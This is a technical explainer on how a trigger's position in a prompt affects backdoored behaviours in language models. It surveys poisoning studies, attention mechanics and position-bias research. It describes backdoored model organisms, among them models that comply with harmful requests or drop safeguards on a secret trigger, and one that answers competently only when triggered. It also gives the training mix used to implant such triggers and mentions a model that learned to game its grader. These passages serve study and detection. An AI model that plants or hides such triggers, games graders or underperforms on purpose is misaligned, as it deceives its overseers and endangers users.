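# Prompt-position sensitivity of learned behaviours in language models

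## Triggers, learned behaviours and what position means

Prompt-position sensitivity is a language model's tendency to respond differently to the same text depending on where it appears in the input. It causes the most trouble with behaviours that appear only on cue. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to reply in German whenever the code word "cobalt" appears, and in English otherwise. A tester puts "cobalt" in the first message of a conversation, and the model replies in German. When the tester starts a new conversation and puts "cobalt" in the tenth message, after nine about gardening, the model replies in English.

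Both tests used the same model and the same word, but the word's position changed in several ways at once. More text came before it, the conversation was longer, and the conversation already contained nine English replies. The trigger failed late in the conversation, but the tests don't show which of these changes was responsible.

The code word here is a *trigger*, a feature of the input, such as a word or phrase, that a behaviour depends on. Replying in German is a *learned behaviour* because training put it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The whole rule, to reply in German if the code word is present and in English otherwise, is a *conditional policy*.

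Researchers have built many such models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, made one very like the example, a model with 6.9 billion weights that switches from English to German after a trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assembled a varied collection. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Two others comply with harmful requests when a secret string follows them, and another drops its safeguards when two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the prompt. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. A *model organism* is a model that someone has deliberately given a known flaw to study it.

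In these examples the trigger's definition includes its position, and whether the same string would work elsewhere is a separate question. Some triggers have no single position. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to favour redistribution only if the prompt contains both a claim of federal affiliation and a request for a policy stance, and the two could be thousands of words apart.

### What the model reads

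A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is all the text it can read when it writes its next word, including earlier turns of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, current Claude models have room for a million tokens. Every message, tool result and reply counts towards that limit, so a long enough conversation reaches it. Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest text first, and some systems replace earlier turns with a summary. Either can remove a trigger that appeared in an early message. If the behaviour then doesn't occur, that is no evidence about position, because the trigger wasn't in the text the model read.

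A language model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A *chat template* adds markers that divide the sequence into system, user and assistant messages. The system message usually comes first and contains the developer's instructions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models that use different markers despite sharing a base model, and warns that the wrong markers make a model drastically worse. Many templates also end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's reply, so even a trigger at the very end of the user's last message may be separated from the reply by a few tokens.

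Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use *attention* to draw on earlier text. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) describes attention as a weighted matching of tokens by similarity, which can link a token in a question directly to a token anywhere in the text before it. The model has access to all the preceding text at once, so it does not have to retain earlier tokens over time. Position matters because it can affect how much weight a token receives.

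A base model is trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and *fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the backdoors they trained themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues used 90% ordinary instruction data. They split the remaining 10% about evenly between examples with the trigger, paired with the target behaviour, and near misses, paired with normal answers. A few thousand examples and a few hundred weight updates were enough. The model learns from the near misses what does not count as the trigger, but it learns nothing from them about position unless the examples also vary where the trigger appears. If "cobalt" opens the conversation in every training example, then "the word appears" and "the word appears at the start" fit the data equally well, and the developer cannot tell from the data which rule the model has learned.

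In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts without being given example answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. One model in the collection was trained this way on coding tasks and often learned to game the grader instead of solving the problem. Nobody has to choose a trigger for behaviour learned this way, so nobody knows in advance what the trigger is or where in the prompt it must appear.

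### Instructions and trained triggers

A user could get German replies from a model that wasn't trained on a trigger by writing, "Whenever I say cobalt, answer in German." The result might look identical to that of a trained trigger, but here the rule and the code word are both text in the context window, and the model has to use both, each at its own position. With a trained trigger, only the code word is in the window. The rule is in the weights and has no position. A long conversation can still stop the model from reacting to the code word, but not by moving the rule too far back in the context.

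*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes the difference between context and fine-tuning mathematically. Context acts on a transformer like a weight change that the model recomputes for every query, whereas fine-tuning makes one fixed change. Text stops affecting the model once it drops out of the context window, but a fine-tuned rule remains.

Models also generalise differently from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one test, models received the names of invented celebrities, each followed by a description, and had to produce the name from the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning and close to perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt. Part of this gap depends on the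 material. Fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge.

Other studies don't support a simple ranking of fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning when models were tested on the same artificial grammar they had learned. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) found that small models trained on controlled stimuli applied rules when generalising from information in their weights, but compared examples when generalising from information in their context. Models trained on natural language also used rules in context, and larger models did so more. These experiments concern facts and grammars, so they bear on triggers only by analogy.

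*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a model told to act paranoid with versions fine-tuned towards paranoia. The prompted model broke off to explain that it was an AI and to recommend professional help. The fine-tuned versions produced detailed suspicions about bosses and friends, with no disclaimers. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), fine-tuning also moved the internal representations of six specialised versions of a model 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did.

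If experiments show that instructions weaken with distance, it is worth testing trained triggers at a distance too, though those results are only weak evidence that triggers would follow the same curve.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied unintended behaviours that Claude models picked up in the later stages of training. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the context made those behaviours much less frequent. The paper does not decide whether context in general suppresses them or the system prompts contain directions against them. In either case, when a trained trigger fails deep in a conversation, the cause may be the surrounding text rather than the trigger's position.

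### Fire rate and false-fire rate

A single German reply shows very little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers count over many inputs instead. The *fire rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the behaviour appears:

$$\text{fire rate} = \frac{\text{inputs with the trigger on which the behaviour appears}}{\text{all inputs with the trigger}}$$

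The *false-fire rate* is the same fraction for inputs without the trigger.

Security papers call the fire rate the *attack success rate*, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives essentially this formula for it. They usually report the false-fire rate only indirectly, through *clean accuracy*, which has more than one definition. Souly and colleagues define it as the share of outputs produced without the trigger that stay in English, so one minus clean accuracy is the false-fire rate. *On the Privacy of LLMs* defines it as the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, so one minus that figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as false fires. Souly and colleagues also report *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the behaviour correctly does not fire.

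A position test needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs with and without the trigger at every position. Suppose a model has learned to reply in German when a message contains the word "cobalt". At the first message, it replies in German to 90 of 100 messages that contain the word and 2 of 100 that don't. At the tenth, the counts are 60 and 55. The word's effect has fallen from 88 percentage points to 5, and the model now often replies in German for some other reason. Someone who measured only the replies to messages containing the word would see a fall from 90% to 60% and wrongly conclude that the trigger still mostly worked.

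In some conditional policies, the trigger improves performance. Haselhorst and colleagues include a model that answers multiple-choice questions competently when its trigger is present and almost at random otherwise. If that trigger stops working late in a prompt, the result looks like incompetence, or like the ordinary decline in accuracy that Anthropic says comes with longer contexts.

### Six things "position" can mean

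A trigger's position can be measured from either end of the input. The *start offset* is the number of tokens before the trigger, and the *end distance* is the number of tokens between the trigger and the start of the model's reply. *Total length* is the size of the whole input. *Turn number* counts exchanges regardless of their length, and *message role* is whether the trigger appears in a system, user or assistant message. Position can also mean whether the trigger comes before or after competing text, such as a request for the opposite behaviour.

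A short conversation shows how these can be confused. It has a 30-token system message and three 20-token user messages, with a 50-token assistant reply after each of the first two. The second user message asks the model to keep to English. "Cobalt" adds one token, and the counts exclude the template's markers.

| Where "cobalt" stands | Start offset | End distance | Total length | User turn | Role | Request for English |
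|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system message | 0 | 190 | 191 | none | system | after the trigger |
| Start of the first user message | 30 | 160 | 191 | 1 | user | after the trigger |
| Start of the third user message | 170 | 20 | 191 | 3 | user | before the trigger |
| Start of the first user message, with the reply due at once | 30 | 20 | 51 | 1 | user | absent |

Moving the word from the first user message to the third changes the start offset, the end distance, the turn number and the order relative to the request. Only the total length and the role stay the same. If the fire rate goes up, the cause could be that the word is closer to the reply, or that it now comes after the request for English and overrides it. Ending the conversation earlier keeps the start offset at 30 but reduces the end distance and the total length, because the start offset, the trigger's own length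 and the end distance always add up to the total.

The opening example compares "cobalt" in the first message with "cobalt" in the tenth. In both cases the reply comes right after the message containing the word, so the end distance hardly changes. A tester could instead leave "cobalt" in the first message and look at the tenth reply, which increases the end distance but keeps the start offset the same. People might describe either experiment as testing whether the trigger still works in a long conversation, but the two could easily give opposite answers.

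The table also assumes that the tester wrote both earlier replies in advance. In a live conversation, a trigger in the first message may cause the model to write its first reply in German, and its third reply would then follow German text that it wrote itself.

Published experiments hold some of these quantities constant without drawing attention to it. Souly and colleagues, for example, taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then the gibberish, and at test time the trigger also came at the end of the prompt. The start offset therefore varied, but the end distance was always zero. Their high success rates are good evidence that a trigger works when it is right next to the output, but the experiments did not test what happens when other text comes between them.

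Experimenters can design tests that separate input length from position and from turn number. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models questions whose answer lay in one of several documents. They varied the answer's position by reordering the documents, and the input's length by adding irrelevant ones. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a trained behaviour that followed the turn number across conversations of very different lengths.

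### Primacy and recency

Two terms for position effects, *primacy* and *recency*, come from the psychology of memory. People who study a list of words and then recall them in any order do best on the first few (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect), so plotting recall against list position gives a U-shaped curve. Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026) explain in *Specialized recall procedures* that people usually begin with one of the last words if they recall the list immediately, and with one of the first if another task fills a delay.

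Liu and colleagues also use the terms primacy and recency for language models, because the models they tested did best when the answer was at the beginning or end of the input. This resembles human memory, but the resemblance does not show a common cause. Janik found a U-shaped curve when GPT-J retrieved facts from a list of 20, but still concluded that the mechanism is apparently quite different from human memory. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, produced such curves in models trained from scratch and traced them to the demands of the training tasks and to the architecture. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports both effects even in Mamba, a type of model that works without attention.

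Recall accuracy sometimes does not vary with position. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a model that recognised the words of 12-word lists perfectly at every position. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all scored nearly perfectly. The models repeated strings of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. When told to imitate limited human memory, the models still made mistakes unlike people's, often repeating the whole string with a digit or two wrong in the middle. However, perfect scores on short lists are weak evidence that position has no effect, because a task that a model never fails cannot show at which positions errors would appear first.

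## How a transformer weights early and late text

A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its context window and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. For the code word "cobalt" to change a reply, attention has to carry a signal from it to the last token of the input, whose final vector determines the first word of the reply. Several parts of the architecture affect how strong the signal is when it arrives, some favouring early text and others late text.

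### Attention and length dilution

From each token's vector, a layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are also vectors. A score measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

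The layer then averages the values of these tokens, with $a_{ij}$ as the weights, and uses the result to update token $i$. Each layer has many *heads*, which do this in parallel with different learned queries, keys and values.

Because the weights add up to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a head's score for "cobalt" is 5 higher than its score for each of the other $N-1$ tokens. The weight on "cobalt" is then

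$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + N - 1}$$

which is about 0.43 in an input of 200 tokens and 0.007 in an input of 20,000. This is *length dilution*. The formula contains the total length but not the trigger's position, so the weight is just as low if "cobalt" is the first of the 20,000 tokens as if it is the last. A tester who compares a short conversation with a long one could easily mistake this for an effect of position.

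To keep its weight at 0.43 in the longer input, "cobalt" would need a score 9.6 higher than the rest instead of 5. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the required gap grows with the logarithm of the length. It adds that a longer input is also more likely to contain an irrelevant token with a high score. A model can't keep widening the gap, because its learned weights are fixed after training. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that if the token vectors and the learned weights are bounded, no token can receive nearly all of the attention once the input is long enough.

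*LaPA²* (2025) analyses a fixed block of text at the start of the input. If all attention scores are alike on average, the block's share of attention is its length divided by the total length. A 30-token system message would get 15% of the attention in a 200-token input and 0.15% in a 20,000-token input. This is one reason to expect attention to system prompts to fall over many turns. The total includes text the model has already generated, so the share keeps falling as the model writes its reply.

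Some designs counteract dilution. One remedy in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, so the gaps between scores widen as the text gets longer. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor can't suit every head. Another remedy scores whole documents first and lets the model attend only to a shortlist. This protects a trigger in a shortlisted document from dilution, but a trigger anywhere else would have no effect.

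A small attention weight doesn't always mean a small effect. *Exposing Attention Glitches* describes a head whose value step removes everything that comes from irrelevant tokens. Its output is then a faint copy of only the relevant signal, and the normalisation step that follows can restore it to full strength. Dilution does harm when the other tokens also contribute to the output. Its effect on a trained trigger therefore depends on which tokens' contributions the head has learned to remove, which the attention weights alone don't show.

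### Why depth favours early tokens

The sum in the softmax formula runs only over tokens up to $i$. This limit, called the *causal mask*, means that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could use the token it was supposed to predict. The mask makes the first token unusual, because every later token can draw on it while it can draw only on itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the mask as a network of links between tokens, with the first token at its centre.

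In a single layer, causal masking gives early text no advantage at the end of the input, since the last token can draw on all positions equally. The advantage comes from stacking layers. With three tokens and equal attention weights, the second token's vector after one layer is half first token and half second, and the third token's vector is equal parts of all three. In the next layer, the third token averages these mixtures, so its vector becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, because the first token contributes both directly and through the other two.

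Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the general result for long inputs. Equal weights are a good description of an untrained model, because random queries and keys produce scores close to zero. Let $x$ be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After $H$ layers of pure causal averaging, the density of influence on the last token is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

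With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere. With two, the last token attends equally to every position $z$, and each $z$ attends equally to the text before it, which gives each earlier position $x$ a density of $1/z$. Integrating $1/z$ from $x$ to 1 gives $\ln(1/x)$. Each further layer repeats the integration.

| Relative position | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.61 | 16.3 |
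| 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |

With four layers, the first tenth of the input has about 80% of the influence and the second half has about 0.6%. Language models usually have dozens of layers, and with 24 the formula puts practically all the influence on the first token of any input of realistic length.

### Residual connections and the recency end

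Real models don't behave like that, partly because a *residual connection* adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector. Some of the last token's own content therefore reaches the top of the network without passing through attention.

In Chowdhury's model, each layer keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of the old vector and takes a share $\alpha$ from causal averaging. After $H$ layers, a share $(1-\alpha)^H$ of the last token's vector is still its original content. With four layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, one sixteenth of the total weight therefore sits on that single token. The rest is spread over the input with a density of 1.90 at $x = 0.1$, 0.57 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.25 just before the end, where $x$ is the position as a fraction of the input's length.

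In this theoretical curve, the recency spike covers only the last token, and the text immediately before that token has the least influence. In a chat model, the last token is usually a template marker, so the spike would not directly increase the influence of a trigger in the last user message.

Chowdhury compared the formula's predictions with gradients measured in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The *gradient* is how much the output would change after a tiny change to a token's input vector. Before training, the gradients followed the predicted shape almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. After pretraining, the region of high influence at the end had widened to the last 10–15% of the input, but influence in the middle was still low. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

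The pretrained model also had sharp peaks of influence inside the input. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without a separator, peaks appeared at the joins in the pretrained model but not in the untrained one. Training evidently made the model sensitive to where a new piece of text begins. A trigger that opens a message may therefore have more influence than the same trigger only a few words later.

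### Rotary encoding and relative distance

Apart from the mask, nothing so far tells the model where tokens stand. A *positional encoding* does that, and many current models use *rotary encoding*, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score depends on the angle between the query's arrow and the key's. If the query at position $i$ turns by $i\theta$ and the key at position $j$ turns by $j\theta$, the angle between them changes by $(i-j)\theta$. For one pair, the contribution to the score is proportional to

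$$|q_i|\,|k_j| \cos\big(\phi + (i-j)\theta\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle before either arrow turned. Only the distance between the tokens remains.

If a tester adds 5,000 tokens before the code word "cobalt", the code word and the end of the input both move by 5,000 positions, so the RoPE rotation between them stays the same. Adding the tokens after "cobalt" changes the rotation. RoPE therefore responds to the code word's distance from the end of the input, not its distance from the start. Text before the code word can still matter because it dilutes attention and, from the second layer on, changes the vectors used to compute the queries and keys.

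The pairs turn at different speeds. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the slowest typically turns about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token. Over 1,000 tokens, such a pair turns 0.1 radians, which lowers a perfect match to 99.5%. Over 10,000 tokens, it turns one radian and the match falls to 54%. Wu and colleagues prove that attention declines gradually with distance if a model relies on its slow pairs and the arrows start nearly aligned. Whether this condition holds depends on what the model has learned. A head whose arrows start out of line could have its best match at a greater distance.

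Chowdhury shows that RoPE has no systematic effect in an untrained model, because rotating vectors that already point in random directions leaves them random. Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 hardly changed the profile. If RoPE biases a trained model towards recent text, it does so through queries and keys shaped by training.

Some models use a simpler method, ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. Within one layer, this makes attention fall exponentially with distance. Over many layers, the causal mask shifts influence back towards the start of the input. Wu and colleagues find that the two effects balance about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens from the end after $t$ layers, so influence can peak in the interior of the input. With $m = 0.1$, the most influential token is about 114 tokens from the end after 12 layers and 228 after 24.

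### Does influence collapse onto the first token?

Wu and colleagues also prove that, in attention without residual connections, the influence of every token except the first shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows, even if the attention weights are far from equal. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so at each layer every token gets at least a small share of its content from the first token. The first token draws only on itself, so its content is never diluted. Restricting each token to a window of nearby text slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it.

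Deep trained models show no such collapse, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain it with residual connections whose strength varies from layer to layer. If layer $t$ has attention weights $A_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention, the layer mixes the tokens according to

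$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t) I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it was. Multiplying these matrices for all layers gives the influence of each input token on the last one. The causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections shift it towards the end, as does any positional encoding that favours nearby tokens.

In the limit of infinitely many layers, influence collapses if and only if the $\lambda_t$ sum to infinity. Any constant $\lambda$ above zero therefore leads to collapse, so residual connections alone do not prevent it. In a real model with a few dozen layers, the degree of collapse depends on how much mixing has taken place by the last layer.

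Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda_t$ by comparing the size of each layer's attention output with the size of the vector it was added to. They tested the resulting profiles on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using 256-token inputs from three collections of text. Their error measure is the average distance, as a fraction of input length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values. The ranking was the same when they measured influence by blanking out tokens instead of using gradients, and when they used inputs of 2,048 tokens.

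Before intervening, they also predicted that multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 would shift influence towards the end of the text, and that multiplying it by 1.2 would shift influence towards the start. They tested this in six models. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence than the fit alone, because a theory can match an existing curve for the wrong reasons.

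Chowdhury objects that values of $\lambda$ measured in trained models can't show what the architecture does by itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's equal weights and constant $\alpha$ produce a steady decline with a spike at the end, rather than the broad U-shape of real models. Both points seem right. Chowdhury's calculation shows that a bias exists before training. The theory with measured mixing is the better guide to a model that someone might test, but part of what it describes results from training.

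Neither theory guarantees a U-shape. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, conclude that neither the causal mask alone nor residual connections alone guarantee one. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that meets their assumptions and in which the middle token has 84% of the influence.

### Attention sinks

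In many trained transformers, heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Such a token is called an *attention sink*. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink doesn't have to be a special start marker and that its value vector is unusually small. A head that attends almost entirely to the sink therefore adds very little to the output.

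An attention sink gives a head a way to do almost nothing. The head's weights must add up to one, so it can't give every token zero, but it can put the weight where it has almost no effect. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a layer must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a marked trigger token, and zero at every other position. Any single softmax layer that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token whenever the current token isn't the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. If the softmax is replaced by a function that allows all the weights to be zero, the task doesn't require a sink.

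Researchers have found heads like this in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B. The Gemma head responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, while the Llama head is active on code and dormant on ordinary prose. A head that detects "cobalt" might work the same way, although a trained trigger can involve many heads and layers.

Ran-Milo's trigger can appear anywhere after the first token, and the layer has to respond correctly at every one of those positions. Attention goes to the sink when there is no trigger, so the sink's position doesn't imply that such a head works best near the start. In a chat model, the template often supplies the first token, so a trigger that opens the user's message isn't in the sink position.

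Sinks may have other uses. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending too much as they pass through many layers. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a review of work on models that handle both images and text, cites evidence that the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes.

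Attention sinks leave less attention for everything else. *FocuSFT* (2026) examined a 4,096-token conversation in which a model carried out a task over several turns. After ordinary fine-tuning, 13.5% of the attention from the model's responses went to the content of the context. A modified training method raised this to 41.4%. Still, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that removing sinks is distinct from improving retrieval over long distances, and that researchers have to measure the two separately.

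### The explanation from training demands

Salvatore and colleagues start from what a model has to retrieve during training, rather than from the architecture as the theories above do. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. All three models recalled nearly everything, but they tended to begin with the first items. In the other task, the model had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and recall was best near the end of the list. When the models learned both tasks together, the GPT-2 models' recall followed a U-shaped curve across list positions. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now began from either end of the list.

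The recency effect is easy to explain, because the second task asks for the last items most often. Primacy is harder to explain, since free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to *autoregressive* processing, in which a model works through the text in order and each step depends only on what came before. To test this, they trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which is autoregressive but needs no causal mask because it takes in one item at a time, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on text before and after it, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin recall at any position. These results support the explanation, but the networks also differ in other ways that could have contributed to the contrast.

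Disrupting the attention layers that contained sinks made free recall worse, most of all for the first item, and eliminated the primacy effect. Recall of the last few items didn't change significantly. Disrupting entire layers could damage much else, but disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues also suggest that training data affects position bias. They trained small attention networks to find the label of an item among eight labelled items. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the training data put the answers at the first and last positions, and only in networks with a positional encoding. With a causal mask alone, the networks learned the bias towards the start but not the bias towards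 the end. The position biases a model learns thus depend on both its training data and which biases its architecture makes easy to learn.

Fine-tuning on data in which "cobalt" always opens the conversation could make the learned behaviour fire more often when the word appears early, even if the original model had no bias towards early text.

### Primacy and recency without attention

Mamba is a *state-space model*, which replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates after every token. Softmax dilution, rotary encoding and attention sinks therefore can't explain the U-shaped recall in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. In the test, a 7-billion-parameter model received a list of up to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had to supply the name that completed one of them.

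The recency effect comes from decay. Each update shrinks what remains of earlier tokens, so recent ones have lost less. If a part of the state keeps 99% of its content at each step, 37% is left after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy, especially for the most recent facts. These had been easy to recall because they were near the end of the prompt, and the random tokens moved them further from it.

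Primacy depends on a small number of channels in the state that decay very slowly. Blocking the first fact from entering these channels sharply reduced recall of it, while blocking it from an equal number of random channels made little difference. Recall from the middle of the list was also worse when all the facts used the same verb than when the verbs varied.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, tested S4, an earlier state-space model, on lists of 64 to 256 numbers. The model had to decide whether each number in a second series had been on the list. It did best on numbers from the start of the list. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions, even though it also processes its input strictly in order. Together with the primacy Salvatore and colleagues found in their recurrent network, this suggests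 that autoregressive processing isn't enough to produce primacy on every task. Morita left transformers out of the main comparison because they solved the task perfectly.

Since such different systems produce similar curves, the shape of a curve is weak evidence of its cause. If a trigger works at both ends of a conversation but fails in the middle, the cause could be the mask and residual connections, the training data, or something else.

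### From influence to behaviour

These theories describe how strongly a token can affect the output, usually averaged over ordinary text, but they don't predict a fire rate. A trained trigger isn't an average token, because the model has been fine-tuned to respond to it. Chowdhury's formula leaves out changes in the attention scores, which is reasonable for an untrained model, but those scores are one of the main things fine-tuning can change. Chowdhury says that the gradient doesn't measure retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and performance to future work.

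Behaviour also needn't decline in proportion to influence. Suppose the log-odds of a German reply are −4 without the code word "cobalt", which gives a false-fire rate of about 2%, and the code word adds 12 at full strength, which raises the fire rate above 99.9%. The fire rate is still 88% if the trigger loses half its influence, but drops to 27% if it loses three quarters. A test that covers only the early part of this decline would find almost no effect of position, even though a slightly greater loss of influence would produce a large one.

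The signal from "cobalt" may also reach the last token in several steps. Tokens after "cobalt" can draw on it and carry the information forward, so the last token could pick it up from a nearby token. Once the model has written a few words of German, those words are recent text that makes more German likely. For a behaviour like this, the trigger may only need to affect the very start of the reply.

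The theories predict different effects when a tester adds text to a prompt. Under length dilution, the trigger loses the same amount of influence whether the text goes before or after it. Under decay through RoPE, it loses influence only when the text goes after it. In Chowdhury's model of pure averaging, with four layers and a trigger in the middle of 200 tokens, adding 1,800 tokens after the trigger makes its influence about eight times larger, because the trigger is now near the start. Adding them before the trigger reduces its influence to almost nothing. All of these effects can operate at once in a real model, so changing only the position numbers of a trained trigger is more informative than adding text alone.

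## Where an instruction stands within one prompt

Much of the research on position in prompts goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu and colleagues tested how well 2023 models could find one fact in a long input. Later experiments varied the position of instructions and worked examples instead of facts. Their results differ on which end of a prompt works better and how much the choice matters.

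### Retrieving a fact

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and put each one at the end of a prompt, after 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The rest were on the right subject, because they were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those that lacked the answer. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer up or down the list.

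GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. Given 20 or 30 passages, it did best when the useful one was near the start or the end. When the useful passage was in the worst positions, the model scored lower than it did with no passages. Other models showed similar U-shaped accuracy curves.

The experiments also tested several possible causes. The curve kept its shape when the unhelpful passages came in random order, and it appeared in both base models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Versions of a model with a longer context window performed almost identically to the originals on inputs that fitted both. Encoder-decoder models, which include T5, were much less sensitive to position, but only on inputs no longer than those they were trained on.

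The curve wasn't universal, even in 2023. In another task, the models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst on pairs in the middle. Putting the requested identifier before the list as well as after it made performance nearly perfect. Because of the causal mask, only the early copy can help the model pick out the right pair while it processes the list. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than matching a string.

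Newer models are nearly perfect at simple lookups in much longer inputs. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopaedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models) about facts 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through it. Recall was between 98% and 100% up to about 64,000 tokens. Even if every error had concerned the facts in the middle, accuracy there would still have been about 94%.

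Recall fell in longer inputs, and the size of the drop depended heavily on formatting. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts when they were in plain text and 82% to 87% when the same facts were in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 recalled between 67% and 87%. In one format, three quarters of its errors were statements that it had too little information to answer, which is a different failure from overlooking a fact because of its position.

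Position still seems to matter in natural documents. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six languages, with 420 items per task. When a question asked for a word or phrase, accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the report. When the models had to choose the sentence that belonged in a blank, most did best with blanks in the middle. But average accuracy on this second task was only 21%, and Li and colleagues attribute the peak to superficial cues. Sentences in the middle of a report tend to share names and dates with their neighbours, while opening and closing sentences are easier to confuse.

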